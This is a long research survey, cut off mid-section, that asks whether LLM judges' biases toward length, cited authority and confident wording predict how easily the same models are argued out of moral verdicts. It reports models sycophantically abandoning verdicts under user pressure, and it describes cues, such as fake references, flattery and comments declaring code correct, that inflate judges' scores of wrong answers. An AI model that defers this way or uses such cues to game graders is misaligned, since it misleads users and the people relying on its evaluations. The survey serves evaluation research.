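# Do the biases of language-model judges predict how easily the same models are persuaded?

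## The two roles, and what prediction between them means

Developers use large language models to score answers on benchmarks, classify content and supply the reward signal when training other models, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. These judges have known biases. They tend to prefer answers that are long, cite an authority or sound confident, even when the content doesn't merit it. The same models also give opinions, including on moral questions, and often drop them when a user argues back. It would be convenient if the grading biases predicted how easily a model is persuaded, because bias is easier to measure. Measuring it takes little more than two versions of a text and a prompt, while measuring persuasion takes a first verdict, an opponent and a conversation. But "predict" can mean several things, and evidence that biases predict persuasion in one sense often doesn't show that they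 do in another.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist notices that a colleague has given a patient twice the right dose. The patient was unharmed. The colleague has corrected the chart, is one warning away from losing the job, and asks the pharmacist to keep quiet. Should the pharmacist report the mistake? One argument for reporting it is that ward staff can only learn from the near misses they record, the next patient may be frailer, and the people who would be harmed by this favour never agreed to it.

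A researcher can put that argument to a model in two ways. She can paste it into a prompt beside an argument for silence and ask which of the two is better. In that case the model has no earlier answer about the pharmacist to defend. Or she can ask the model what the pharmacist should do, wait for it to answer "keep quiet", and then send the argument for reporting as a user's reply. The argument is worded the same way both times, but in the second case the model has already given a verdict and the user disagrees with it.

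In the *judge role*, the model scores or compares texts without having stated a position of its own. In the *target role*, the model has given a verdict and receives an argument intended to change it. The target also has to answer a different question, which is what the pharmacist should do rather than which argument is better. Philosophy teachers give high marks to essays whose conclusions they reject, and a model could do the same.

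Some setups fall between the two roles. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) give a model the arguments of two opposing advocates and have it decide the legal case itself rather than score the advocacy. A grader can also become a target of persuasion. If someone objects after it has declared answer A better, it can keep or give up that verdict, even though the verdict is about a piece of text.

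### The model as judge

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two main forms of grading. In scoring, the model receives one text and returns a number, say 7 out of 10 for the argument about near misses. In pairwise comparison, it receives two texts and names the better one. Ye and colleagues used comparison for most of their tests because a model that scores a text without a reference answer is easily swayed by other content in the prompt.

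To look for a bias, the researcher runs the comparison twice, the second time with a single feature of one text changed. This feature, called the *cue*, is something about an argument that can vary while the reasons stay the same, such as its length, a cited expert or assertive wording. Keeping the reasons the same is hard. A second language model often writes the altered version, with instructions to change the form and keep the meaning, but a careless rewrite can add a new reason or make an existing one less clear.

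The pharmacist argument can carry each of the cues that matter here. If it makes the point about near misses three times and adds a sentence on how much hospitals matter to the public, it is longer but no better. A judge that then rates it higher shows *verbosity bias*, a preference for longer text beyond what its content justifies. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses this kind of redundant but fluent padding. If the argument instead adds that Professor Marsh, who chairs a medical ethics board, takes the same view, a judge that rates it higher for this shows *authority bias*, a preference for text that cites experts, institutions or references, whether or not they support it. Professor Marsh is made up, and Ye and colleagues also used invented sources in their tests, with a model generating the book references, web links and quotations.

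*Confidence bias* is a preference for assertive over hedged wording, such as favoring "she must report it, and there is no serious case for silence" over "on balance she should probably report it". Many papers also use "confidence" to mean a model's certainty about its own answer, which they measure by asking for a number from 0 to 100 or by reading off probabilities. A model can be quite sure of its verdict and still be easily swayed by an assertive tone, so the two need separate measurements.

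*Position bias* is a change of preference when the same two texts appear in the opposite order. It depends on the layout of the prompt and has no exact counterpart in the target role, where the user's argument always comes after the verdict. It matters mainly as something to control for. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, noticed that their test data from Ye and colleagues always showed the better answer first, so they shuffled the order to keep a judge that favoured the first answer from looking accurate.

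They also spotted a less obvious problem, which is that the result can depend on which of the two texts carries the cue. A fake citation may make a judge trust an answer more, or it may make the judge suspicious. It misleads a judge that rewards citations only when it is on the worse answer, and one that distrusts them only when it is on the better answer. An experimenter who always adds the citation to the worse answer will therefore miss the second kind of bias. Nobody can say beforehand which of two moral arguments is worse, so it makes sense to put the cue on each side in turn.

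### How to tell that a model has changed its mind

The usual measure in the target role is the *flip rate*, the share of verdicts that change when the model is challenged and asked again. On a graded scale, researchers also need a threshold for what counts as a change. *Jagged Judges* (2026), Meta researchers' stress test of nine models, counts only moves of two or more places on a five-point scale, so a move from 4 to 3 is not a flip.

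A flip rate misses shifts that don't reverse the model's decision. If the model recommended silence in 90% of repeated trials before the argument and in 60% afterwards, its most frequent answer is the same, but it gives that answer less often. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Mougan and Pi, 2024) therefore reports both the share of decisions that change and the change in how likely the model is to choose an action.

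Another approach is to have a second model read the conversation. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) uses a second model to rate each reply 0 (not convinced), 1 (partly convinced) or 2 (fully convinced). This works for free-form replies, but it makes the measurement of the target depend on a judge. If the second model mistakes a long, courteous answer for a concession, its bias will affect the persuasion scores, and a similarity between the two roles might come from the measurement method. Having the target give its verdict in a fixed format is safer because no second model has to interpret it.

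When a question has a known right answer, a *corrective flip* moves the verdict towards that answer and a *corrupting flip* moves it away. To separate the two, Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compute how often a model adopts a challenging answer when its first answer was correct and how often it does so when its first answer was wrong. The second rate should be much higher than the first.

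A flip alone doesn't show why the model changed its answer. The point about frailer patients may have convinced it, or any objection might have had the same effect. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user because the user holds the view, not because of the reasons given, and it can look just like being convinced. One way to distinguish the two is to object without giving reasons. Kim and Flanigan (2026) do this in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, using nudges that cite an endorsement by experts or by a majority without explaining why the endorsed answer is right. Kim and Khashabi instead present the same counterargument once as a user's rebuttal and once as one of two answers to compare. If a model accepts it more readily from a user, the reasons can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases.

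A model can also look persuadable merely because its verdicts are unstable. Suppose a model reverses one verdict in five whatever anybody writes. If every challenge opposes the first verdict, all these reversals go towards the challenger's side, and the model looks 20% persuadable. If a coin flip decides which side the challenge supports, the model still reverses one verdict in five, but on average half of the reversals go towards the challenger's side and half go away from it, so the net movement is zero. Choosing the challenger's side independently of the model's first verdict is called *counterbalancing*, and it makes it possible to distinguish movement towards that side from instability. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) measures this movement by taking the share of verdicts that match the challenger's side after the challenge and subtracting the share that match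 it after a neutral request to reconsider. Counterbalancing reduces statistical power, because half of the challenges now support the verdict the model has already given and so cannot win it over.

### The effect of a cue

None of these measures yet isolates what Professor Marsh contributes. For that one needs the *cue effect*, the change in how often an argument wins when the researcher adds the cue and holds all else fixed. "Winning" means something different in each role, so the formula has two versions, with P for the share of cases:

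Judge role: cue effect = P(judge prefers the argument, with cue) − P(judge prefers the argument, without cue)

Target role: cue effect = P(final verdict is on the argument's side, with cue) − P(final verdict is on the argument's side, without cue)

If every argument opposes the model's first verdict and there are only two possible verdicts, the model ends on the argument's side exactly when it flips. The target version is then a difference between two flip rates. The cleanest way to measure it is to branch the conversation after the first verdict, sending the plain argument in one branch and the version that mentions Professor Marsh in the other.

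Here is an example with invented numbers. A model acting as a judge compares arguments for and against reporting in many dilemmas like the pharmacist's. It prefers the argument under test in 50% of cases, and in 62% when an expert's name is attached to that argument. The same model then gives its own verdicts, and the researcher sends it arguments against those verdicts.

| Invented example | Judge prefers the argument | Verdict flips |
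|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | 50% | 20% |
| Same argument with a cited expert | 62% | 23% |
| Cue effect | 12 points | 3 points |

Citing an expert raises the judge's preference for a text by 12 percentage points, from 50% to 62%, and raises the share of moral verdicts the target flips by 3, from 20% to 23%. The 23% alone could suggest that authority moves the model nearly twice as much in conversation as in grading. The judge's 62% is rarely misread this way because 50% clearly means no preference between two texts, whereas a flip rate has no such natural baseline.

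The 20% of verdicts that change do so for different causes. Some change when the researcher merely asks again, some because a user objected, and some because the argument was good. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 2% of verdicts change on plain repetition and 9% after a bare "I disagree". Then chance accounts for roughly 2 of the 20 points, the objection for 7 and the argument for 11. The cue accounts for none of them. Researchers have included such baselines in their studies. *Jagged Judges* measures how often verdicts change under repetition and trivial edits of the prompt, and Dutta and Moharir run both an exact repeat and a neutral request to reconsider.

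For graders, Lukassen and colleagues do the subtraction by sending each original prompt twice and recording how often the verdict stays the same (the consistency rate), then doing the same after adding the cue (the robustness rate). The consistency rate minus the robustness rate is what they call the excess. If 97% of verdicts stay the same on repetition and 88% stay the same when a fake citation is added, the excess is 9 points. This removes chance but discards the direction of the change. If a citation shifts ten verdicts in its favor and ten against, the excess is large but the cue effect is zero. Comparing the two roles usually requires knowing the direction, which only the signed version gives.

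The subtraction in the cue effect cancels unsteadiness that is equally present with and without the cue, but not unsteadiness that the cue itself creates. For example, mentioning an expert can make a model more likely to revise its verdict in either direction. If every challenge opposes the first verdict, these extra revisions would look like deference to the expert. Counterbalancing the challenges makes it possible to tell the two apart.

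The 12-point effect in the judge role and the 3-point effect in the target role are not directly comparable, because a preference near 50% has more room to move than a flip rate near 20%. The expert multiplies the argument's odds by about 1.6 in the judge role and about 1.2 in the target role, so the gap remains but is smaller than four to one. The 3-point effect is also hard to detect. With 1,000 dilemmas in each condition, treated as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points either way, so the effect in the target role might be zero, though the 12-point effect in the judge role would be clear. Branching the conditions from the same first verdicts narrows the margin, often by a good deal, but a null result in the target role from 100 dilemmas would still show very little.

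### Four things "predict" can mean

The weakest claim, about direction, is that a cue that helps an argument with a judge also helps it with a target. The invented example fits this claim if the 3 points are real. Knowing the direction helps a developer choose which cues to test in conversation. But the claim can fail. For example, padding might raise an argument's score with a judge that treats length as thoroughness, yet have no effect on a target that already has a verdict, or even make the target hold to that verdict more firmly.

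A stronger claim is that a cue's effect is about the same size in both roles, so a cue that shifts the judge by 12 points should shift the target by about 12 points. The example does not meet this standard. Estimating persuasion risk directly from a judging benchmark requires this stronger claim, which is hard to satisfy because the two effects come from different questions, baselines and prompts.

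The claim about *models* is that those more biased as judges are also more persuadable. Testing it requires several models, however many dilemmas each one answers. The natural tool is a rank correlation, which ranks the models from least to most biased as judges and from least to most persuadable, then measures how well the two orders agree. Spearman's coefficient, the usual version, is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

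Suppose five models have authority effects of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 points as judges and, in the same order, 1, 4, 2, 3 and 9 points as targets. The first and last models keep their ranks, the second moves up by two, and the third and fourth each drop by one. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the coefficient is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Shuffling the five ranks at random would produce a value of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Many comparisons in this field involve only five to fifteen models, often including related models from the same company, so a high coefficient is weaker evidence than it may seem.

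Ranks don't depend on units, which suits a comparison between preference points and flip points, but for the same reason they don't measure the size of an effect. If every model's effect as a target were exactly a quarter of its effect as a judge, the rank correlation would be perfect and the claim about size would be false. Conversely, if two models had judge effects of 4 and 12 and target effects of 12 and 4, the averages would match but the models' order would be reversed.

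"More persuadable" is also ambiguous. It can mean a larger cue effect in the target role or simply a higher flip rate. A model that gives in to almost any objection, regardless of who endorses it, would have a high flip rate but an authority effect close to zero. A correlation between judging bias and overall flip rate may therefore show only that some models are easily swayed in general, not that a particular cue affects them in both roles.

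The remaining claim is about *items*, the individual dilemmas. For a single model, the dilemmas can be ranked by how often its preference changes when the judgment is repeated, the two texts are swapped, or a cue appears. The claim is that the dilemmas with the least stable judgments are also the ones on which an argument can flip the model's verdict. *Jagged Judges* uses Spearman's coefficient across items to test whether the items on which judgments change under one kind of pressure are also the ones on which they change under another.

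This claim is quite likely to be true simply because some questions are close calls. If the cases for reporting and for silence are nearly balanced for a given model, a reshuffled prompt, a mention of a professor or a mild objection can each change its answer, but none of them will if one case is much stronger. The correlation would be real and useful for flagging risky questions, but it would give no reason to think that authority works the same way in both roles. It would hold even if every cue effect were zero. A study that finds that unstable items are also persuadable therefore does not test the claims about direction, size and models.

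### When no answer is right

If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a user persuades it that the answer is Canberra, the flip is corrective. A flip from Canberra to Sydney is corrupting. The pharmacist's case has no established correct answer. A model that switches from staying silent to reporting may have noticed something it had overlooked, or it may have given in to pressure, and the flip looks the same either way.

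One response is to judge flips against existing labels. Kim and Flanigan take moral scenarios from the labelled benchmark ETHICS and call a flip harmful if the model abandons the labelled answer and beneficial if it adopts it. They state explicitly that they do not regard the labels as objective moral truth, but use them as a fixed reference so that the same calculation works for moral and factual questions. This is unobjectionable for a scenario in which somebody steals from a blind man, but in the pharmacist's case "harmful" would mean little more than "different from what the annotators chose". *Jagged Judges* is stricter and excludes the dataset without a ground truth from its count of corrective and corrupting flips.

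Suttle and Lillis try to avoid the problem by using appeal court cases in which at least one judge dissented, so competent people have already disagreed about them. They ask how much the model's decision depends on which advocate wrote the arguments, rather than whether the decision is right. They also point out that a decision-maker has to be open to persuasion, which is often missing from studies of flipping. A model that never changed a moral verdict would have a flip rate and cue effects of zero, but arguing with it would be pointless. Low numbers in the target role are therefore not good by themselves.

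The cue effect partly avoids this problem, because measuring it needs no answer key. The arguments with and without the cue give the same reasons for the same conclusion. If the one with the cue wins more often, something other than those reasons made the difference, whether or not the pharmacist ought to report. This inference is strong for padding, provided that the padding really adds nothing, but weaker for the other cues. An expert's agreement can be evidence. It is reasonable to trust a toxicologist on whether a double dose is dangerous, though philosophers disagree about how far one person should defer to another on a moral question. An assertive tone may also carry some information about how sure the speaker is. An ethics chair's agreement might deserve a little weight if the chair is real and none if the chair is invented, but the model often has no way to check.

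This affects how to interpret a gap between the roles. If Professor Marsh's opinion deserves no weight, the judge's 12 points are further off than the target's 3, and the model does better when challenged than when grading. If her opinion deserves a little weight, the target may be about right. The opposite pattern, in which a cue hardly moves the judge but sways the same model once it has a verdict to defend, would be more worrying, and a judging benchmark would not detect it.

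## Length, authority and confident wording when a model grades

A judge that gives long, well-referenced answers higher marks is not necessarily biased, because length and references often go with quality in everyday text. An argument for reporting the pharmacist's colleague, for example, may be long because it contains more reasons, and one with references may come from someone who looked things up.

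Experimenters can separate the cue from the quality in several ways. They can lengthen a text with material that cannot improve it, such as program code that never runs. They can leave both texts unchanged and swap only the labels that name their authors. Or they can attach the cue to an answer they know is wrong, so that any rise in the mark is a mistake, however informative the cue usually is. Much of the research uses mathematics and programming, which have clear right answers. None of the experiments below were designed to test moral arguments, so at most they suggest how a judge would grade an argument about the pharmacist.

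### Length

Some early evidence doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. In a side experiment, they told the debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and debaters with more words earned higher ratings from the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that their judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, and capped each debater's arguments at 150 words in the main experiments. But a debater with 300 words can also include more evidence from the story, so the side experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from length alone.

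Ye and colleagues' CALM tests, published the same year, keep the content closer to constant. For length, they took 500 mathematics and science questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and had a model lengthen the worse one. For authority, they added an invented reference to the worse answer in 150 pairs from datasets of user preferences. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the test was simply repeated and when the cue was added, and the difference between the two.

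| Judge | Repeated | Padded | Excess (length) | Repeated | Fake reference | Excess (authority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.8% | 90.0% | 9.8 | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0% | 91.5% | 7.5 | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 97.7% | 2.1 | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| GLM-4 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 8.3 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.9% | 95.2% | 4.7 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
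| Qwen2 72B | 99.4% | 88.4% | 11.0 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |

Padding changed 2 to 11 verdicts in every 100 beyond chance. Most of these changes probably favoured the padded answer, since it was the worse one and judges would normally have rejected it. When Ye and colleagues lengthened answers further, verdicts became less stable. Some models favoured the extra length and others penalised it, so the direction of the effect has to be checked for each judge.

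Code allows a stricter test, because adding a function that is never called makes a program longer without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether programs solved a given task. They used 200 competition problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per problem. Adding one unused function changed the judges' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, in no clear direction.

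Adding more unused functions did shift verdicts in a clear direction, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python programs, the one judge that Moon and colleagues tested this way. Eight unused functions made the programs more than five times as long. The judge then accepted 53% of the wrong programs, up from 37%, and 89% of the right ones, up from 80%. It became more lenient towards both, as one would expect if it rewards length, but Moon and colleagues point out that they can't fully separate length from apparent complexity. The unused functions came from working solutions to other problems, so they are more like competent paragraphs on a related subject than the same point made three times.

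Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this seems to help them resist length bias when they judge. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the small model Qwen 3 4B with this "thinking" mode on and off. They took pairs with verifiable answers and had another model lengthen the answer that should lose. The judge's consistency score was 73.86 without thinking and 83.48 with it.

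The gain under padding may not be specific to verbosity bias, because thinking helped almost as much in another test in the same paper. Jayarao and colleagues also inserted an irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants, for instance that it volunteers at an animal shelter. On the same two categories of question, their figures average to a consistency of 84.3 without thinking and 92.8 with it. Thinking thus added 8.6 points in this test, compared with 9.6 under padding. Consistency was still lower under padding, by about 10 points without thinking and about 9 with it. The two tests did not use exactly the same items, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that thinking made this judge more consistent in general and left most of its response to padding in place.

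### Authority

In the authority columns of the CALM table, adding a fake reference changed 15% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, but simply repeating the judgment changed 14%. The gap between the two rates was larger for ChatGPT, at 24 points, and for GPT-4o, at 14. With only 150 pairs, a gap of a few points could be chance. Fake web links affected the judges less than fake book references and quotations did.

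The table doesn't show that authority is the stronger bias, because the two excess columns can't be compared directly. The answers differed clearly in quality in the mathematics and science pairs, but often not in the preference pairs. Ye and colleagues suggest that biases looked larger on the preference pairs for this reason, since a bias has more effect when the choice is close.

The models can be compared by their rank on each bias, and the two rankings hardly agree. GPT-4o was the least affected by padding and the second most affected by fake references. The rank correlation across the six judges is 0.26. Six models are too few to settle anything, but this correlation doesn't support the idea that a general gullibility shows up under every cue. A model's verbosity score may not predict even its authority score as a judge, let alone how it behaves when someone argues with it.

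Khan and colleagues found a related problem in their debates. Their software checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. They told the judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes believed unverified ones. Khan and colleagues call this sycophancy, though in the terms used here it is closer to authority bias.

#### Wrong answers with an expert's approval

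Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, used GPT-4o to write faulty solutions to questions from six mathematics benchmarks, and people checked the results. Fourteen judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence that used one of seven rhetorical techniques: claiming an expert's approval, claiming that most people agreed, appealing to the judge's earlier assessments, flattering the judge, appealing to its role as a fair evaluator, stressing the effort behind the solution, or asking for sympathy. Because the solutions were wrong, nobody could defend a higher score by saying that experts are usually right.

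These sentences raised the scores of wrong solutions by up to 8% on average. The appeal to earlier assessments, which Hwang and colleagues call consistency, had the largest effect. For example, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set of competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19.

Authority ranked fairly high among the seven persuasion techniques. Hwang and colleagues give detailed results for four judges on six benchmarks, or 24 combinations. The expert's approval raised the average score in 18 of them, the fourth-highest count. In those 18, the average increase was 2.49%, second only to consistency at 3.55%. Across all 24, it was about 1.5%, or roughly 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

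Even this small average comes mostly from the oldest judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored endorsed solutions higher on all six benchmarks, by 4.6% on average. GPT-4o scored them lower on five of the six, by about 1% overall. Extra length cannot explain the pattern, because a plea for sympathy also makes a solution longer but raised scores in only 7 of the 24 combinations.

Hwang and colleagues also had Qwen 2.5 14B compare pairs of solutions, adding the persuasive sentence to one side. The expert's approval raised that side's share of wins from 36% to 41%, largely by turning ties into wins. With 100 questions, a five-point difference could easily be chance. On the scoring task, telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced some effects but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because the judge used the persuasive sentence in its justification. This is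 hard to reconcile with the benefit of reasoning that Jayarao and colleagues found. But the two studies used different cues and models, and a model trained to think before answering may use its reasoning differently from one that is only told to explain itself.

Moon and colleagues ran the equivalent test on code by adding a comment that credits the program to an expert. Across the four languages and four judges they report in most detail, the comment never changed accuracy by more than 4.5 percentage points, or nine programs out of 200. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually became more lenient, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B often became slightly stricter.

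A comment that credits the program to a beginner did more harm. It made judges less willing to accept the program in 95% of cases and changed accuracy by 5.6 points on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on correct JavaScript programs fell by almost 19 points. Studies that only add a prestigious source will miss this side of authority bias. For the pharmacist, this result suggests comparing Professor Marsh's endorsement with no endorsement and with an admission that the speaker knows little about hospitals.

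#### Shortcuts that the judge doesn't mention

The cleanest way to control for quality is to keep the texts the same and change only what the judge is told about their authors. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six judges pairs of texts followed by a line about each author, then swapped the lines and asked again. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations for lay readers and 100 pairs of short creative pieces. Because only the lines changed, any consistent shift in the verdicts must come from them.

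GPT-4o chose an explanation 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled "expert" and the other "unknown source" than when the labels were swapped. With "human" in place of "expert", the difference was 7 points. Swapping changes the labels on both explanations, so measured from an unlabelled pair the expert effect would be nearer 9 points, and some of that may be distrust of the unknown source. Gender labels give a rough idea of the background noise, since they shifted the judges' choices by between −6 and +4 points with no consistent direction. The 18-point difference for "expert" is well above that noise, but the 7-point difference for "human" is barely above it.

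Labels about education had much larger effects in some models. On the creative pieces, Qwen3 235B favoured the "educated" author by 74 points, Claude 3 Haiku by 65 and GPT-4o by only 8. Averaged over all cues, shifts were larger for the creative pieces (about 23 points) than for factual explanations (about 18). Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. If so, authority might sway a model more on a moral dilemma than on a mathematics problem, because the dilemma has no answer to check. This is an extrapolation, since judging a story is quite unlike judging an argument.

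The judges gave a reason for every verdict, but the reasons were a poor guide to which labels changed their choices. GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label. Qwen3 235B cited the education label in 76% of its reasons when judging factual explanations but in 13% when judging the creative pieces, where the label shifted its choices most. It also mentioned ethnicity labels in 46% of its reasons on factual explanations, though its choices shifted by only 3 points.

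Ye and colleagues had described authority bias as visible in judges' explanations, because in their case studies the explanations praised the fake references. Both observations may be right. A reference is part of the answer, so a judge can list it as a merit, whereas a label about the author is harder to present as a quality of the text. Either way, a developer who audits a judge by reading its explanations will miss much of its bias.

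A judge that can check the facts for itself can still defer to a false expert warning, even after verifying the right answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judges that can run tools and inspect the results. In one example, two judges assessed the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also received a false expert warning marked the transfer as failed, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. One example cannot show how often this happens.

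### Confident wording

Researchers have studied confident wording less. Khan and colleagues list "overconfidence" among the biases of their judges, but they mean a judge's certainty about its own verdicts.

The largest experiment here is *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 2,000 answers to factual questions, adding either a booster (a phrase that signals certainty) or a hedge (a phrase that signals doubt). People checked and corrected the rewrites. Five judge models then used a reference answer to mark each answer right or wrong, so they had little need to rely on tone.

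Most of the judges accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of one model's correct answers in plain wording, 90% with a booster (a phrase expressing certainty) and 48% with a hedge. Hedging also cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 53% to 13%. Llama 3 70B was much steadier, accepting 95%, 94% and 92% of the correct answers, and in general the effect was smaller in larger models.

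Most judges preferred plain wording, and boosters did not help, so much of their apparent preference for confidence may be a dislike of hedging. Comparing boosted answers with hedged ones will show a large preference for confidence, but comparing them with plain answers may show no preference, or a slight one for the plain answers.

Some of that dislike might be reasonable. In one sample from the study, the writer claims to have no definitive answer and then gives one, and a strict grader could count that as declining to answer. But human judges in the study went by correctness and were not swayed by the markers. When the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's output, the model judges switched to a weaker model's output in over 30% of cases.

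A small study of job interviews had a similar result. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared hedged and confident answers with the same technical content. Llama 70B rated candidates at least basically competent in 7 of 11 confident interviews and 2 of 11 hedged ones. If the interviews are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in twelve, so the result is suggestive at best.

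Some evidence suggests that assertiveness itself also helps. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, making one of two candidate texts more assertive shifted the outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points under the standard prompt. The effect depended heavily on the instructions. One alternative prompt cut it to between 0 and 2 points, and another raised it to between 8 and 14. This evidence seems to conflict with the finding that boosters do no better than plain wording. Perhaps a firmer tone throughout a text works differently from a stock phrase expressing certainty in a short answer, though neither experiment tested that.

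Moon and colleagues tested something close to confident wording by adding a comment that declares the program correct. With the comment, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 83% of the correct Python programs, up from 49%, and 42% of the wrong ones, up from 17%. The effect was weaker in GPT-4o but still larger than that of the expert comment. However, such a comment makes a claim about the answer and doesn't change the answer's own tone. An argument that reporting the colleague is "obviously" right is partly a claim of this kind and partly a change in tone, so this result can't replace a test of tone.

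The evidence on confident wording is limited, especially for recent models. The one large experiment used judges from 2024 or earlier, the interview study is very small, and the 2026 result depends on the prompt.

### The best-established bias

Newer judges are not clearly less biased overall. Lukassen and colleagues ran CALM-style tests on five language-model judges from 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Averaged over twelve tests, the median judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average also covers cues such as emotional tone, so it can't show that any particular bias has persisted. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for twelve biases, including length, authority and assertiveness, and reports that even a strong judge like Claude 3.7 Sonnet remains highly susceptible to several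 of them.

Of the three cues, the evidence of bias in models from 2024 and 2025 is strongest for authority. More experiments have tested it, on more judges, and the label swaps rule out differences in quality. Researchers have studied verbosity bias for longer, but the controlled results on newer models come mainly from one small Qwen model and one Gemini model, and some judges penalize extra length. The penalty for hedging is more consistent in direction, but fewer experiments have tested it.

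Authority bias is well established, but it is not necessarily large or uniform. As a grader, GPT-4o favoured explanations with an expert label by 18 points, yet it marked wrong mathematics slightly lower when an expert had supposedly approved it. A judge's authority score on one benchmark is therefore a doubtful guide even to its grading on other tasks, and a prediction about moral persuasion would have to hold when both the task and the model's role change.

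## The same cues when the model's own moral verdict is the target

Once a model has said that the pharmacist should keep quiet, Professor Marsh's name can persuade it only by making it retract that answer. Researchers have tried to change models' moral verdicts with whole conversations, a bare endorsement, an extra sentence in the story, and arguments for a chosen point on a scale. Measuring the cue effect requires adding a cue to an argument while keeping its reasons fixed. None of these experiments does that, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect.

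### Arguing a model out of its choice

*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether a model would change its choices in 100 ambiguous dilemmas when another model argued against them. Each dilemma had two possible actions, and the first model answered six equivalent wordings of each dilemma. The second model then argued for the action that the first had not chosen. After four turns of conversation, the first model answered again.

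One of the study's two measures, the decision change rate, is an ordinary flip rate. The other, the change in action likelihood, is the average absolute change across dilemmas in how often the model picks an action. If the model recommends reporting in 30% of its answers before persuasion and 70% after, that dilemma contributes 0.4. Because the measure ignores direction, a shift away from the persuader's side adds as much as a shift towards it, and random variation raises the average instead of cancelling out.

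Eight models each served as both the persuader and the model being persuaded. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their choice in almost half of the dilemmas, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more resistant. Susceptibility varied far more between models than skill at persuading did. Without differences in susceptibility, judging bias could not predict which models are easier to persuade. The researchers found no clear predictor of susceptibility, though they did not look at judging bias. No model family stood out, and the role of size was unclear.

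The type of dilemma mattered too. When Llama 3.1 70B argued with Claude 3 Haiku, the change in action likelihood was 0.49 on ambiguous dilemmas and 0.06 on clear-cut ones. The persuader always opposed the first choice, though, so some of the changes on ambiguous dilemmas might have happened without any persuasion. The clear-cut dilemmas can't serve as a control for this, because a model rarely changes its answer on them anyway.

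The benchmark in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on 38 contested claims in Brazilian Portuguese, with a simulated user arguing each side in separate conversations. In the "direct" mode, the user asks for the model's opinion and presses for an answer over five turns. In the "indirect" mode, the user never asks for an opinion but argues with growing force. A separate model classifies the final reply as endorsing the claim, rejecting it, staying balanced or refusing to engage.

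Nogueira and colleagues call a model sycophantic on a topic if it endorses the claim when the user supports it and rejects the claim when the user opposes it. A model that answered at random would count as sycophantic on a quarter of topics. The median model was sycophantic on 50.0% of topics in the direct mode and 78.9% in the indirect mode. As in 2024, the models varied widely. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 34% in the direct mode to 95% in the indirect mode, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 5% to 8% and Kimi K2 fell from 32% to 24%.

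The results do not establish that arguing works better than asking. The user argues with facts, data and comparisons with other countries, so a model that is convinced by good reasons gets the same label as one that merely defers. The scoring also differs between the modes. In the indirect mode, the model that scores the transcript checks for signs of concession instead of a stated opinion, so it may count politeness as agreement.

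Only some of the topics are moral, such as euthanasia, the death penalty and veganism. Others include pension reform and the shape of the Earth. On euthanasia and veganism, almost all of the nine large models mirrored the user even in the direct mode. Nogueira and colleagues also report that the simulated user's skill at arguing seemed to matter only when the model already had an opinion. If that holds up, cues that make an argument seem more skilful might sway a model more when it has a settled verdict than when it is neutral, but they did not vary such cues.

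### An expert's approval without a reason

Kim and Flanigan come closest to isolating the effect of authority. They gave nine models 2,000 moral questions and 1,000 factual ones, each with two options. They then repeated each question below a note in which experts or a majority endorsed one option without giving reasons. In the strongest authority note, the endorsement came from award-winning authorities and leading experts.

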